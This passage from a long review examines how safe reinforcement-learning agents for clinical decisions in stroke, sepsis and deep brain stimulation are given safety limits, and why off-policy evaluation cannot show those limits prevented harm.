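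Measuring safety by whether an agent stays within its limits doesn't show whether those limits prevent harm. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support via Digital Twin* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) puts a safety gate between an agent and its synthetic patients. The gate checks vital signs and contraindications, and the safety score is the share of recommendations that pass it. All five learning algorithms scored 99.9 per cent in one evaluation and 100 per cent in another, including one whose average return in the first evaluation was less than half that of the others. Because the algorithms' scores were identical in each evaluation, they can't be used to tell which algorithm is safer.

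The patient model in the first evaluation also rules out sudden deterioration. Each vital sign runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.05 per step. Oxygen saturation therefore needs at least three steps to fall from 0.90 to below 0.80, where the gate forces a conservative treatment. A real patient with a blood clot in the lung could deteriorate much faster. Qin and colleagues list the accuracy of the simulator and the gate's fixed thresholds among their limitations.

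Bad results in a simulator are more informative than good ones. If an agent keeps choosing actions near the edge of its safe set even when the boundary is known exactly and the patient never changes, there is little reason to expect it to behave better in a clinic. Good results would be more convincing if one team built the simulated patients and another chose the limits without seeing the simulator's equations. This would expose limits that work only because they match the simulator, but it would still miss any harm that neither team knew about.

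## Patient records: guideline rules and limits drawn from past practice

Unlike simulations, hospital records show what happened to real people, but only under the treatments their doctors chose. A designer can use these records to build a safe set either by checking each patient's record to see which exclusions from clinical guidelines apply, or by allowing only the treatments that doctors commonly gave to similar patients. The agents in this section learned from existing data and were not used to treat patients.

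### Guideline masks in a stroke registry

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained agents on the records of 44,894 patients from a Korean registry of ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. Each agent chooses from the same six options twice, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Three options use antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood platelets from clumping, and two use an anticoagulant, which slows clotting in a different way. The sixth is conservative treatment with neither type of drug.

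Four guideline rules form the action mask:

| Finding in the record | Options masked |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) | the three antiplatelet options |
| Platelets below 50,000 per microlitre | the three antiplatelet options |
| Bleeding inside the skull, or creatinine above 3.0 mg/dL (a sign of kidney failure) | the two anticoagulant options |
| Clot-dissolving treatment in the last 24 hours | all five drug options |

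The rules mask all five drug options for a patient with atrial fibrillation and a creatinine of 3.5. If conservative treatment is masked too, the software forces a conservative fallback action. None of the rules, as described, masks conservative treatment, but the first is labeled as requiring an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation. If the software enforces that requirement literally, this patient has no options left and gets the fallback.

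The rules have gaps even when the record is complete. Low platelets rule out antiplatelet drugs but not anticoagulants, and bleeding inside the skull rules out anticoagulants but not two antiplatelet drugs together. In both cases, the drugs still allowed also raise the risk of bleeding. Rhee also lists the clot-dissolving rule as covering both steps, including discharge, which usually comes well after the 24 hours are over. The listing may be left over from an earlier version of the model with three steps.

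Two more rules, on statins in patients with liver disease and on drug allergies, could not be applied because the registry doesn't record either condition. A patient's safe set could therefore include a drug she is allergic to. This raises $e$, the share of patients with a wrong safe set. Checking the same record again would never reveal the mistake, whereas repeating an exercise test that gave a wrong reading can produce a different one.

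The learned policy's recommendations broke the rules 6 per cent of the time, and the mask corrected every violation. This fits Huang and Ontañón's finding that training with a mask doesn't teach an agent to avoid the blocked actions. But the figure doesn't measure injuries, and the study had no unmasked agent for comparison. The registry also lacks the repeated clotting, platelet and haemoglobin measurements that Rhee considers necessary for monitoring bleeding, the main danger of these drugs.

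### An improvement that disappeared

At first the masked agent seemed to do better than the physicians. Its reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee estimated its performance with fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy method that trains a model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The agent's advantage was 0.0069 (p = 0.048), rising to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward also penalised early worsening. Both differences were statistically significant but small. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 units of reward, so even the larger advantage is only about 0.06 of a point.

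Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from baseline information, which explained 70 per cent of the variation. The new reward was the predicted score minus the actual score. A patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 now counts as a success, while one who was predicted to score 1 and did so counts as neutral, even though the second patient had a much better reward under the old method. With the same correction for early worsening, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

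In principle, this correction shouldn't change the comparison at all. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based only on their baseline condition changes both totals by the same amount. The estimated advantage nevertheless fell by three-quarters, which suggests that the evaluation had been crediting the agent with differences in how ill patients were to begin with. (The new reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which may account for part of the fall.)

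The E-value, a common robustness check, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the advantage of 0.0101 it was 18.37, which looks very reassuring, but the problem came from severity that the registry did record. The mask could not have revealed it either, because an agent can follow every guideline and still be no better than the doctors, especially where they already follow the guidelines. In the registry, for example, more than 80 per cent of patients with atrial fibrillation received an anticoagulant.

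### Keeping to common treatments

The guideline mask still let the agent choose rare treatments. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the agent often recommended an anticoagulant without a statin, although only 2.5 per cent of all patients had received that treatment. The mask removed the antiplatelet options for these patients, which may have made the agent more likely to recommend it.

The argument against allowing rare treatments is that their average outcomes are estimated from few patients. Among 400 past patients in a similar condition, a treatment that 5 per cent received has 20 results, and one that 1 per cent received has only 4. The standard errors of their average outcomes are 0.22 and 0.5 standard deviations respectively. An agent that chooses the treatment with the highest average will tend to pick a rare one whose results were good by chance. If five treatments are equally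 good and each has 4 results, the highest observed average will exceed the true average by about 0.58 standard deviations in expectation. Zhao warns that a policy may recommend rare actions precisely where the data give the least support.

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is the best-known system with a limit of this kind. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses from 25 combinations of doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they allowed it only decisions that clinicians made relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended combination more than 5 per cent of the time.

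That is a loose standard, since each of the 25 combinations would have had a share of 4 per cent if clinicians had chosen at random. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the recommended combination had a share of 5 per cent or less. The limit excludes treatments that almost nobody gave, but it still allows the agent to recommend a treatment that only one doctor in twenty would have chosen.

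Common treatments can also be harmful. Komorowski and colleagues write that clinicians often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, and that the excess may damage organs later. A limit based on frequency would allow this practice because it is common. It would also exclude a good treatment that few doctors use, which adds to the restriction gap.

How often an action appears in the records also depends on how the designer groups patients. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) show that doctors gave different vasopressor doses to patients in the same recorded state, and attribute this to differences in the patients' histories. A dose that is rare in the group overall may be common among patients with a particular history.

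Practice also changes over time. When Rhee trained an agent on stroke records from before a 2018 guideline update, its choices matched only 65 per cent of the treatments given after the update. A safe set drawn from the older records might have excluded some newly recommended treatments because they had been rare.

A limit based on past practice is therefore best understood as removing actions the agent has too little data to evaluate. It doesn't show that the remaining actions are safe. Zhao makes a similar point about cautious learning algorithms, whose conservatism is "not a certificate of clinical safety". It makes sense to apply guideline exclusions first and then remove options that appear too rarely in the records. If no option passes both tests, the patient gets the fallback action or a doctor decides.

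### Sudden changes in dose

A dose that is common in itself can be dangerous as a sudden change. The body clears the vasopressor noradrenaline within minutes, so stopping a high dose abruptly can make blood pressure collapse, and starting one abruptly can cause very high pressure or a dangerous heart rhythm. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, checked how often a learned policy made the largest change available, between no vasopressor and the top dose level. They then trained a modified policy that had information about the previous dose and a penalty for the largest jumps. The results for 2,160 test patients were:

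| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of decisions with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modification removed most of the jumps, along with about three-quarters of the estimated advantage over clinicians. Avoiding sudden changes may make treatment less effective. Much of the original advantage may also have been an error, produced by extreme doses about which the records contain little information. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

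The penalty applies only to dose changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The five dose levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so a jump from 0.04 to 0.786, a change of 0.746, is not penalized. As written in the paper, the penalty also depends on the network only through which dose scores highest, so it provides no gradient for training. The information about the previous dose may therefore explain most of the improvement.

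A hard mask that allowed changes of only one or two levels at a time, much as the givinostat rules did, could have brought the 7.9 per cent to zero. But clinicians made the largest jump in 57 of these patients, and some of those patients may have needed it because their blood pressure was collapsing. A strict limit on dose changes therefore needs an exception for emergencies and a definition of what counts as one.

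Fang and colleagues tried to learn the limits from the records instead of writing them by hand. They trained a model to imitate treatment histories, then set its target reward unrealistically high so that it generated reckless ones. A second network learned to give the clinicians' histories low scores and the reckless histories high scores. An agent then learned to maximise reward while keeping this score below a cap.

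The share of vasopressor doses above 0.75 was 2.3 per cent for clinicians, 7.4 per cent for a standard learned policy and zero for the new agent. For dose changes above 0.75, the figures were 2.5, 21 and zero per cent. An agent using a hand-written cost function also reached zero on both measures, but only because it never gave any vasopressor.

Fang and colleagues say their agent is not overly conservative, but its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range they describe as typical. A patient in severe shock who needed 0.3 would not have received it. Counting unsafe doses does not identify patients who get too little.

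Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with this maximum. A policy that gives no vasopressor has a root-mean-square error of 0.32 relative to the clinicians' doses. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 could therefore have an error of at most 0.43, but the paper reports 1.13. Unless the two results use different units or different versions of the agent, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Sets of near-optimal doses

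A set-valued policy gives the clinician several acceptable options instead of a single recommendation. *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions* (Li, Zhou and Zhu, 2023) describes a method by Tang and colleagues (2020) that builds sets of near-optimal actions so that the clinician can take part in the decision. According to Li, Zhou and Zhu, the method doesn't work when the agent has to learn entirely from existing records.

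Their own method addresses a problem with continuous doses. Many agents draw a dose from a normal distribution, which gives every dose some probability, including doses far above anything safe. The new method gives zero probability to all doses outside a near-optimal region. Let $Q(a)$ be the estimated long-term value of dose $a$. The dose stays in the region if

$$\int_{a':\,Q(a')>Q(a)}\big[Q(a')-Q(a)\big]\,da'<2\mu$$

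The integral adds up the advantages of all the better doses, and $\mu$ is the largest total the designer accepts. If the value falls off as $\alpha(a-a_0)^2$ on either side of the best dose $a_0$, the region extends $\sqrt[3]{3\mu/2\alpha}$ in each direction. With $a_0 = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1$, the permitted doses run from about 7.5 to 12.5. Doubling the width requires a $\mu$ eight times as large. The region can also have several separate parts, for instance if a low dose and a high dose both work better than a medium one.

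The method selects near-optimal doses by their estimated value, so the region they form can include unsafe doses. If the model overestimates the value of a dangerous dose because a few patients happened to survive it, the region may centre on that dose. Narrowing the region would then not protect patients, and would make it depend even more on the estimate. A baseline assessment therefore has to remove unsafe doses before the agent looks for near-optimal ones.

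### Limiting states as well as actions

A series of common treatments can still lead to a condition that no past patient was in. A small increase in vasopressor may be routine at every step, but after ten increases the patient may have a combination of dose, fluid and blood pressure that never occurs in the records. The agent's predictions for that patient are guesses. The region that Yan and colleagues learn from hospital records therefore covers both patient states and treatments. Their agent has to keep expected departures from this region below a cap as it plans ahead.

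They tested the method, OGSRL, on 18,923 intensive care stays for sepsis. The full version also limits how often blood oxygen falls below 92 per cent or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. The table compares each learning method with and without the limit to the region:

| Learning method | Agreement with clinicians, without → with | Estimated mortality, without → with |
|---|---|---|
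| Conservative Q-learning | 79% → 91% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
| Model-based, no physiological limits | about 0% → 57% | none → 2.3% |
| Model-based, with physiological limits | about 0% → 55% | none → 1.4% |

The corresponding mortality figure for standard care was 6.3 per cent. The full method therefore reduced estimated mortality by 78 per cent, and it raised the estimated reward by 51 per cent. No hospital used the method's policy, so these estimates don't mean that fewer patients died.

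By Yan and colleagues' own mortality estimates, limiting the agent to the region improved performance only for the model-based methods, though they say it did so for every learning method. Conservative Q-learning, which already avoids unusual treatments, did slightly worse with the limit. The model-based agents planned using a learned model of the patient, and without the limit they almost never agreed with clinicians. Presumably they found treatments that worked only in the model. This is good evidence that model-based agents need such a limit, but weaker evidence that the resulting treatment is safe.

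The mathematical guarantee also assumes that polynomials define the region's boundary, but the experiments used a simpler kernel-based approximation.

### A penalty for individual harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes a rival approach. Li and colleagues leave every treatment available and subtract a penalty for the estimated chance that a patient does worse than she would have done on a reference treatment:

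$$\text{utility}=\text{outcome}-\beta\times\text{harm rate}$$

In their example with four patients, surgery at both decisions totals 30, while surgery followed by medication totals 29 with half the harm. The two plans differ only at the second decision, where surgery totals 12 and medication 11, or 3 and 2.75 per patient. Surgery at that decision harms two of the four patients, so its utility per patient is $3-0.5\beta$, and the agent switches to medication once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

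This approach can detect harm in a treatment that is common, permitted by every guideline and good on average. But the penalty doesn't identify which two of the four patients surgery would harm. All four are in the same recorded state, so they get the same treatment. If a baseline test separated them, the two who benefit from surgery could have it and the other two could have medication. This would do better than either plan, with a total above 30 and no harm at the second decision.

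Li and colleagues also applied the method to HIV treatment, using 8,916 synthetic patients with monthly measurements over five years. The agent chose among four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. Assuming no correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments, the results were:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
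| Penalty $\beta=3$ | 5.32 | 12% |
| Penalty $\beta=5$ | 5.11 | 8% |
| Penalty $\beta=7$ | 5.10 | 7% |
| "Behaviour" policy | 3.35 | 38% |

A penalty of 3 more than halved the estimated harm and reduced the outcome by 12 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that historical treatment could be significantly improved, but the "behaviour" policy in the last row represents that treatment poorly. It gives each combination as often as it appears in the data, regardless of the patient's condition, so it unsurprisingly did about as well as random choice, which scored 3.36.

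The harm rate still depends on the assumed correlation, which can't be determined from records. If 60 per cent of patients recover on drug A and 50 per cent on drug B, choosing A could harm anywhere from none to 40 per cent of patients.

Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with assumed correlations of 0.5 and 1. The penalty reduced estimated harm by at least half in every case. But the policy without a penalty has a harm rate of 26.8 per cent under all three assumptions, even though their formula makes the rate depend on the correlation. They may have calculated that figure only once. If so, the table shows how the assumption changes the learned policy but not how much it changes the estimate of harm.

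A large enough expected benefit can outweigh this penalty, as it can any other, so the penalty is better used within a safe set than in place of one.

### Why off-policy evaluation can't show that a limit prevented harm

The harm a limit prevents is the difference between two quantities:

$$\text{harm prevented}=H(\pi)-H(\pi_x)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the harm patients would suffer under the unrestricted policy, and $H(\pi_x)$ is the harm under the same policy with the limit. If the safe set follows past practice, the records may contain enough similar treatment to estimate $H(\pi_x)$. But estimating $H(\pi)$ requires patients who received the excluded options, and a limit based on frequency excludes those options because few patients received them. The estimate of $H(\pi)$ is therefore least reliable for patients whose treatment the limit would change. The sepsis results of Yan and colleagues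 include no mortality estimate for the model-based agents without the limit.

Importance sampling, a common method of off-policy evaluation, gives each past patient a weight that reflects how much more likely the new policy is than the doctors to choose the treatment she received. Patients whose treatment the new policy would never choose get a weight of zero. In Rhee's stroke data, a few patients had such large weights that the 44,894 records were only about as informative as 94 equally weighted ones. If none of 94 patients suffered serious harm, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the harm rate would still be about 3 per cent. Even in a randomised trial, showing that a limit on the agent's actions reduces serious harm from 2 to 1 per cent would take about 2,300 patients in each group.

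The patients whose treatment matches the policy may also be unusually healthy. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have mild sepsis with a mortality of 5 per cent, and 20 have severe sepsis with a mortality of 50 per cent. Doctors give vasopressors to all the severe patients and to 20 of the mild ones. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches only the 60 untreated mild patients, so its estimated mortality is 5 per cent, compared with 14 per cent under the doctors' treatment. No weighting can correct this, because every severe patient was treated.

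Jeter and colleagues (2019) reported a similar result with the AI Clinician's method. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for such a policy uses only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor on average than clinicians gave. Their reply explains the odd result well, and the result doesn't prove the AI Clinician's score wrong. But they also concede that the estimator can give a policy a high score because of the patients it happens to match.

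The same weakness affects a common graph that plots mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. Jia and colleagues and Fang and colleagues take low mortality at a gap of zero as a sign of a good policy. But mildly ill patients tend to survive and need little or no vasopressor, so a policy that favours low doses will match the doses many of them received.

Different estimators can also rank the same policy in opposite ways. Fang and colleagues compared their agent with nine other policies. It ranked best of the ten under weighted importance sampling, with a score of −3.51, but worst under a doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with a model of the outcome. There it scored −3.08, against −1.55 for giving no vasopressor or fluid. Only the rankings can be compared between the two estimators, because their scores are on different scales. Taking the value directly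 from the agent's own predictions is also unreliable. In Rhee's experiments, this produced estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Zhao recommends reporting several estimators but treating agreement among them only as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions and can all be wrong together.

Records also do not show what would happen when staff use the system. Doctors may ignore a recommendation or follow it too readily, and blocking a dangerous dose prevents no harm if they would have rejected it anyway. An entry in the record may show only that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient received it.

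A better comparison would use hospitals that adopted a treatment rule at different times, or whose prescribing habits differ for reasons unrelated to their patients. Rhee tried both approaches to estimate the effects of the stroke drugs. The first used 39,947 patients from ten hospitals that had adopted treatment with two antiplatelet drugs at different times between 2010 and 2020. This method requires outcomes at the hospitals to follow parallel trends, and they did not. The second compared hospitals with high and low rates of anticoagulant prescribing. Their patients differed significantly on 10 of 28 characteristics, so a difference in outcomes could not be attributed to the drug.

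## Brain and spinal stimulation: limits measured in each patient

Hospital records rarely show how a patient would have responded to a treatment her doctors avoided. With an electrical stimulator, a clinician can often find this out in a single session by raising the strength in steps and observing the patient's response. Several research teams have used such sessions to set personal limits for implanted devices that adjust their own output. Most of these devices follow fixed thresholds and do not learn, so their trials provide evidence about setting limits but not about learning within them. Only a few small studies have tested learning systems in people.

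### Deep brain stimulation

In Parkinson's disease, the brain cells that make dopamine die, and movement becomes slow, stiff and shaky. Deep brain stimulation treats these symptoms with electrical pulses. A surgeon places thin leads deep in the brain, usually in the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, and connects them to a generator in the chest that usually delivers 125 to 140 pulses a second. Clinicians fine-tune the treatment mainly by adjusting the current, measured in milliamps (mA). Too little current leaves the patient stiff or trembling, while too much can cause tingling, slurred speech or involuntary movement (dyskinesia).

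A conventional device delivers the same current all day, although the patient's needs change with medication, sleep and physical activity. An adaptive device also records electrical activity through the leads. Activity in the beta band, at 13 to 30 cycles a second, tends to rise when slowness and stiffness get worse and to fall with medication or stimulation. The device raises the current when beta activity passes a threshold and lowers it when beta activity drops.

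A clinician sets the threshold and the lower and upper limits on the current. The current strengths between these limits are the device's safe set, and the session in which the clinician finds the limits is the baseline assessment. The device responds to the patient's state by a rule that her results never change, so it has a policy but does not explore.

### Finding the two limits

Wilkins, Petrucci and colleagues (2025), in *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, describe the baseline session in detail. Their seven patients all had trouble walking, and six had freezing of gait, in which the feet seem stuck to the floor. Each patient already had a clinical strength, the current that a clinician had settled on for everyday use. After stopping their medication, they went through these steps:

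1. The patient steps in place for 100 seconds in a harness with the stimulator off, while force plates record each step.
2. She repeats the task at strengths from 25 to 125 per cent of her clinical strength, in random order.
3. The lowest strength that gives an acceptable improvement in walking becomes the minimum. If tremor is her main symptom, the minimum must also largely suppress the tremor.
4. The highest strength that causes neither side effects nor worse walking becomes the maximum. It can't exceed 125 per cent.
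5. The current wanders at random between the two limits for several minutes while she sits and reports any tingling. If the changes bother her, the researchers slow them down.
6. The device runs in adaptive mode while the researchers adjust its threshold.

One patient was frozen for the whole test at 0 and 25 per cent, and for most of it at 50 per cent. Her walking improved noticeably at 75 per cent and kept improving up to 110 per cent, so her range was 75 to 110 per cent. The average range for the group was 78 to 108 per cent, or 2.8 to 3.8 mA.

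Mrs Adler's safe set needed only an upper limit, because an easy session on the bicycle does her no harm. The safe set for a patient with Parkinson's disease also needs a lower limit, because symptoms return if the current drops too far. One of the seven patients could not tolerate having the stimulator off at the second visit.

Negi, Cui and colleagues (2025) set the limits differently in *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, which tested eight patients at 60 pulses a second instead of the usual 140. They kept the 125 per cent cap, but if they found no strength above the clinical one that left walking unimpaired, they used the clinical strength as the maximum.

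Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, let the current vary between 0.5 and 1.0 times the clinical strength and did not search for a personal maximum. They set the floor at half strength to keep treating symptoms other than walking problems, and because earlier research had found limited benefit when the current could fall to zero.

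In ADAPT-PD, the largest trial, clinicians set the upper limit when patients were off medication and needed the most stimulation, and the lower limit when they were on medication and needed the least (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024, *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*).

| Study | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkins and colleagues | lowest strength that helps walking enough | highest without side effects or worse walking, up to 125% of clinical strength |
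| Negi and colleagues | lowest strength that helps walking enough | highest tolerated without worse walking, up to 125%; otherwise the clinical strength |
| Louie and colleagues | 50% of clinical strength | 100% of clinical strength |
| ADAPT-PD | lowest that controls symptoms on medication | highest safe strength that controls symptoms off medication |

For a patient with a clinical strength of 3 mA, the ceiling can be at most 3.75 mA under the 125 per cent rule and 3 mA under the rule of Louie and colleagues. The lower ceiling is much better supported, because she has lived with that strength for months but may have had only minutes at 3.75 mA. The 125 per cent cap is a precaution rather than a measured limit.

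But the lower ceiling may also leave a larger restriction gap. The patient whose range reached 110 per cent would have lost some of her best settings. In a Berlin study of eight patients, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), the final upper limit averaged 2.28 mA, compared with an average clinical strength of 2.04 mA. A ceiling at the clinical strength would have excluded some of the settings their clinicians chose.

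### Random changes worked as well as adaptive ones

Wilkins and colleagues compared four conditions in a double-blind test: no stimulation, constant stimulation, adaptive stimulation and random stimulation. For the random condition, they shuffled each patient's own adaptive pattern. The current stayed within the same limits and delivered similar energy, but its changes were no longer related to beta activity.

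Compared with no stimulation, overall movement scores improved by 60 per cent with adaptive stimulation, 59 per cent with constant stimulation and 58 per cent with random stimulation. The three also didn't differ significantly in how much they reduced freezing. No adverse event during adaptive stimulation forced a patient to stop, although this is weak evidence that the treatment is safe.

The random condition resembles an untrained agent that picks strengths without regard to the patient's state. Patients did well under it, which is consistent with the harm bound, since the bound depends on the limits and not on the policy. But if random choices work as well as informed ones, an agent has little to gain by learning which strength to use at which moment. Seven patients are too few to rule out a modest difference, however, and each condition lasted at most about two hours. The benefits of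 adapting to medication or sleep would take longer to appear.

Negi and colleagues' experiment shows how much a range of strengths depends on the other settings. At 60 pulses a second, two of their eight patients had an immediate return of symptoms and could not continue. All three patients who froze with the stimulator off walked better with 60-pulse stimulation, whether constant or adaptive. But the remaining six patients' overall movement scores were no better at 60 pulses a second than with no stimulation, while their usual 140 pulses a second clearly helped. An agent that can change both the current and the pulse rate therefore needs a safe set of tested combinations rather than separate limits, as with current and pulse length.

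### Side effects below the ceiling

Louie and colleagues ran a randomised feasibility trial with five patients. Their device detects when a leg swings forward and changes the current within a fraction of a second, on every step. During initial testing in the clinic, the left and right steps became slightly more even in length.

Three of the five then took part in a double-blind crossover trial at home. Each spent 8 to 10 days on constant stimulation, on stimulation that rose during the leg swing, and on stimulation that fell during it. The odds of reporting fewer falls were 4.35 times as high with rising stimulation as with constant stimulation, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20.22. One of the three never fell under any condition and another rarely did, so the result comes mainly from one person. Patients were also more likely to report worse stiffness with both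 adaptive types of stimulation, and one patient froze more often.

Louie and colleagues report no adverse events, but three patients had side effects during the search for stimulation settings. One had involuntary movements, one had visual disturbances and one felt a muscle pulling near the jaw. All three effects stopped when the patients went back to their clinical stimulation settings.

None of these patients received more than their clinical strength, and the pulse rate, pulse width and electrode contacts stayed the same, so the likely cause is the speed or pattern of the changes. The current could initially change by at least 1.9 mA in 0.4 seconds, nearly 50 times as fast as the 0.1 mA per second that Wilkins and colleagues used. As with sudden changes in vasopressor dose, a limit on each setting doesn't protect a patient from a jump between two permitted values. The limits need to include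 a maximum rate of change, which step 5 of the Stanford session measures.

### The long-term trial

ADAPT-PD tested two threshold rules. The single-threshold mode moves the current between the two limits in a quarter of a second. The dual-threshold mode adjusts the current over minutes and holds it steady while beta activity stays between an upper and a lower threshold. Clinicians had up to two months to refine the settings. Patients then used one or both modes, each for 30 days, and could continue with their preferred mode for about ten months.

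*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 68 people, of whom 45 reached the 30-day evaluation. The researchers defined good time as time when symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. They counted a patient as a success if the patient lost less than two hours of it a day compared with constant stimulation. The success rate was 91 per cent with the dual-threshold mode and 79 per cent with the single-threshold mode, against a target of 50 per cent.

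The two-hour margin is generous, and the researchers chose it after the fact. Medtronic's *ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* reports average gains of 1.3 hours a day with the dual-threshold mode and 0.6 hours with the single-threshold mode. Patients knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, which could have influenced the diaries these figures come from. Medtronic, which makes the device, acknowledges that the trial can't show that adaptive stimulation is better than constant stimulation.

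Patients seemed to like adaptive stimulation. Of the 45 patients, 44 went on to the long-term phase and 40 later chose extended access, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Trial: Adaptive DBS Is Tolerable, Effective and Safe*.

Medtronic's figures for harm related to stimulation differ a good deal between phases:

| Phase | Patients with adverse events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and adjustment | dyskinesia in 24.5%, worse Parkinson's symptoms in 22.6% | all but one event (insomnia) resolved with reprogramming |
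| 30 days, single threshold | 8 of 35 (22.9%) | none serious |
| 30 days, dual threshold | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | none serious |

Much of the harm occurred while clinicians were still looking for the right settings. The harm bound excludes it because the bound covers only harm that occurs after the agent starts treating. Mrs Adler's exercise test had to bring on the first signs of ischaemia to find her limit, and in a stimulation session clinicians likewise find the maximum by approaching or passing it. A thorough assessment makes errors in the safe set less likely but exposes the patient to more of what the set is meant to exclude.

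The later figures also leave out 7 of the 52 patients whom clinicians tried to set up. These 7 dropped out before the evaluation and may be the people for whom no range worked well. None of the remaining 45 had a serious event, but the 95 per cent upper limit on the true share of patients who would have one is about 7 per cent.

### Learning systems tested in people

Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, reviewed 239 studies and found no system in routine clinical use. Of the 73 studies on adaptive stimulation, only two tested a model on patients from a different institution. Most of the 239 studies used supervised learning, which predicts or classifies from labelled examples and does not choose treatments by trial and error.

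In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani and colleagues (2022) let an algorithm choose the stimulation settings. A smartwatch measured the patient's tremor, and Bayesian optimisation picked the next setting to try. They tested the system in 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. In one version, a clinician set the maximum safe current beforehand. In another, the algorithm worked upwards from low currents to find the limit, much as SafeOpt does. The best automated settings controlled tremor about as well as the patients' clinical settings. The search took about 15 settings with the clinician's limit and 18 without it, so finding the limit added little time. This approach suits side effects that appear at once and fade when the current drops.

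Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, used reinforcement learning in four patients. Every two seconds, the agent looks at the last 20 seconds of beta activity and chooses a share $a$ of the clinical strength, from 0 to 1. Its reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-0.3\,a & \text{if beta activity is then below a threshold}\\ -1-0.3\,a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

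Reducing the current from 100 to 60 per cent lowers the penalty by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points at each step. Leaving aside later effects, this raises the expected reward if the probability of high beta activity increases by less than 12 percentage points. The reward doesn't include side effects. It also leaves out tremor, hand speed and the patient's opinion, which the researchers recorded for each session and used to judge the policies.

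To collect the first data, a program picked stimulation strengths at random between a floor and the clinical strength. Gao and colleagues set the floor to keep stimulation safe and acceptable to patients. The floor applied to this random phase, but the agent could later choose strengths down to zero. The researchers trained the agent on stored data between monthly visits, not during treatment. They used off-policy evaluation to pick promising policies and tested two to four of them at each visit under close supervision.

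The learned policies ran for about 15 hours in total, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. They used 20 to 55 per cent less stimulation energy than constant stimulation. On most measures of beta activity, hand speed, tremor and patient satisfaction, they did not differ statistically significantly from constant stimulation. With only four patients, this is weak evidence that the treatments work equally well.

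The study barely tests the upper limit, because the reward already penalises strong stimulation. This agent is more likely to stimulate too weakly, so the lower limit matters more, though it did not constrain the trained agent. If the reward favours saving energy, the designer should set a lower limit from a baseline session and keep it in the action mask.

The study offers a rare check on off-policy evaluation because patients later received the policies that the method had scored. Gao and colleagues built a model of each patient to predict the results of six policies, and this approach generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. Such a test is more convincing than an estimate from records alone, though the new policies were close to what the same patients had already received.

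The third system controlled leg muscles through the spinal cord. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) worked with one paraplegic patient with a 16-contact electrode array in the spine. They wanted to activate one muscle group at a time. After 132 starting configurations based on clinical knowledge, the patient had 504 further trials over a month. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. Three of the algorithm's recommended configurations were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury.

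If each trial used a different configuration, that is an unsafe rate of 0.6 per cent. The algorithm's safety rule can't account for such a low figure. Where SafeOpt relies on the lower end of the confidence interval, this method can use the upper end. A setting $x$ passes if

$$\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge 0$$

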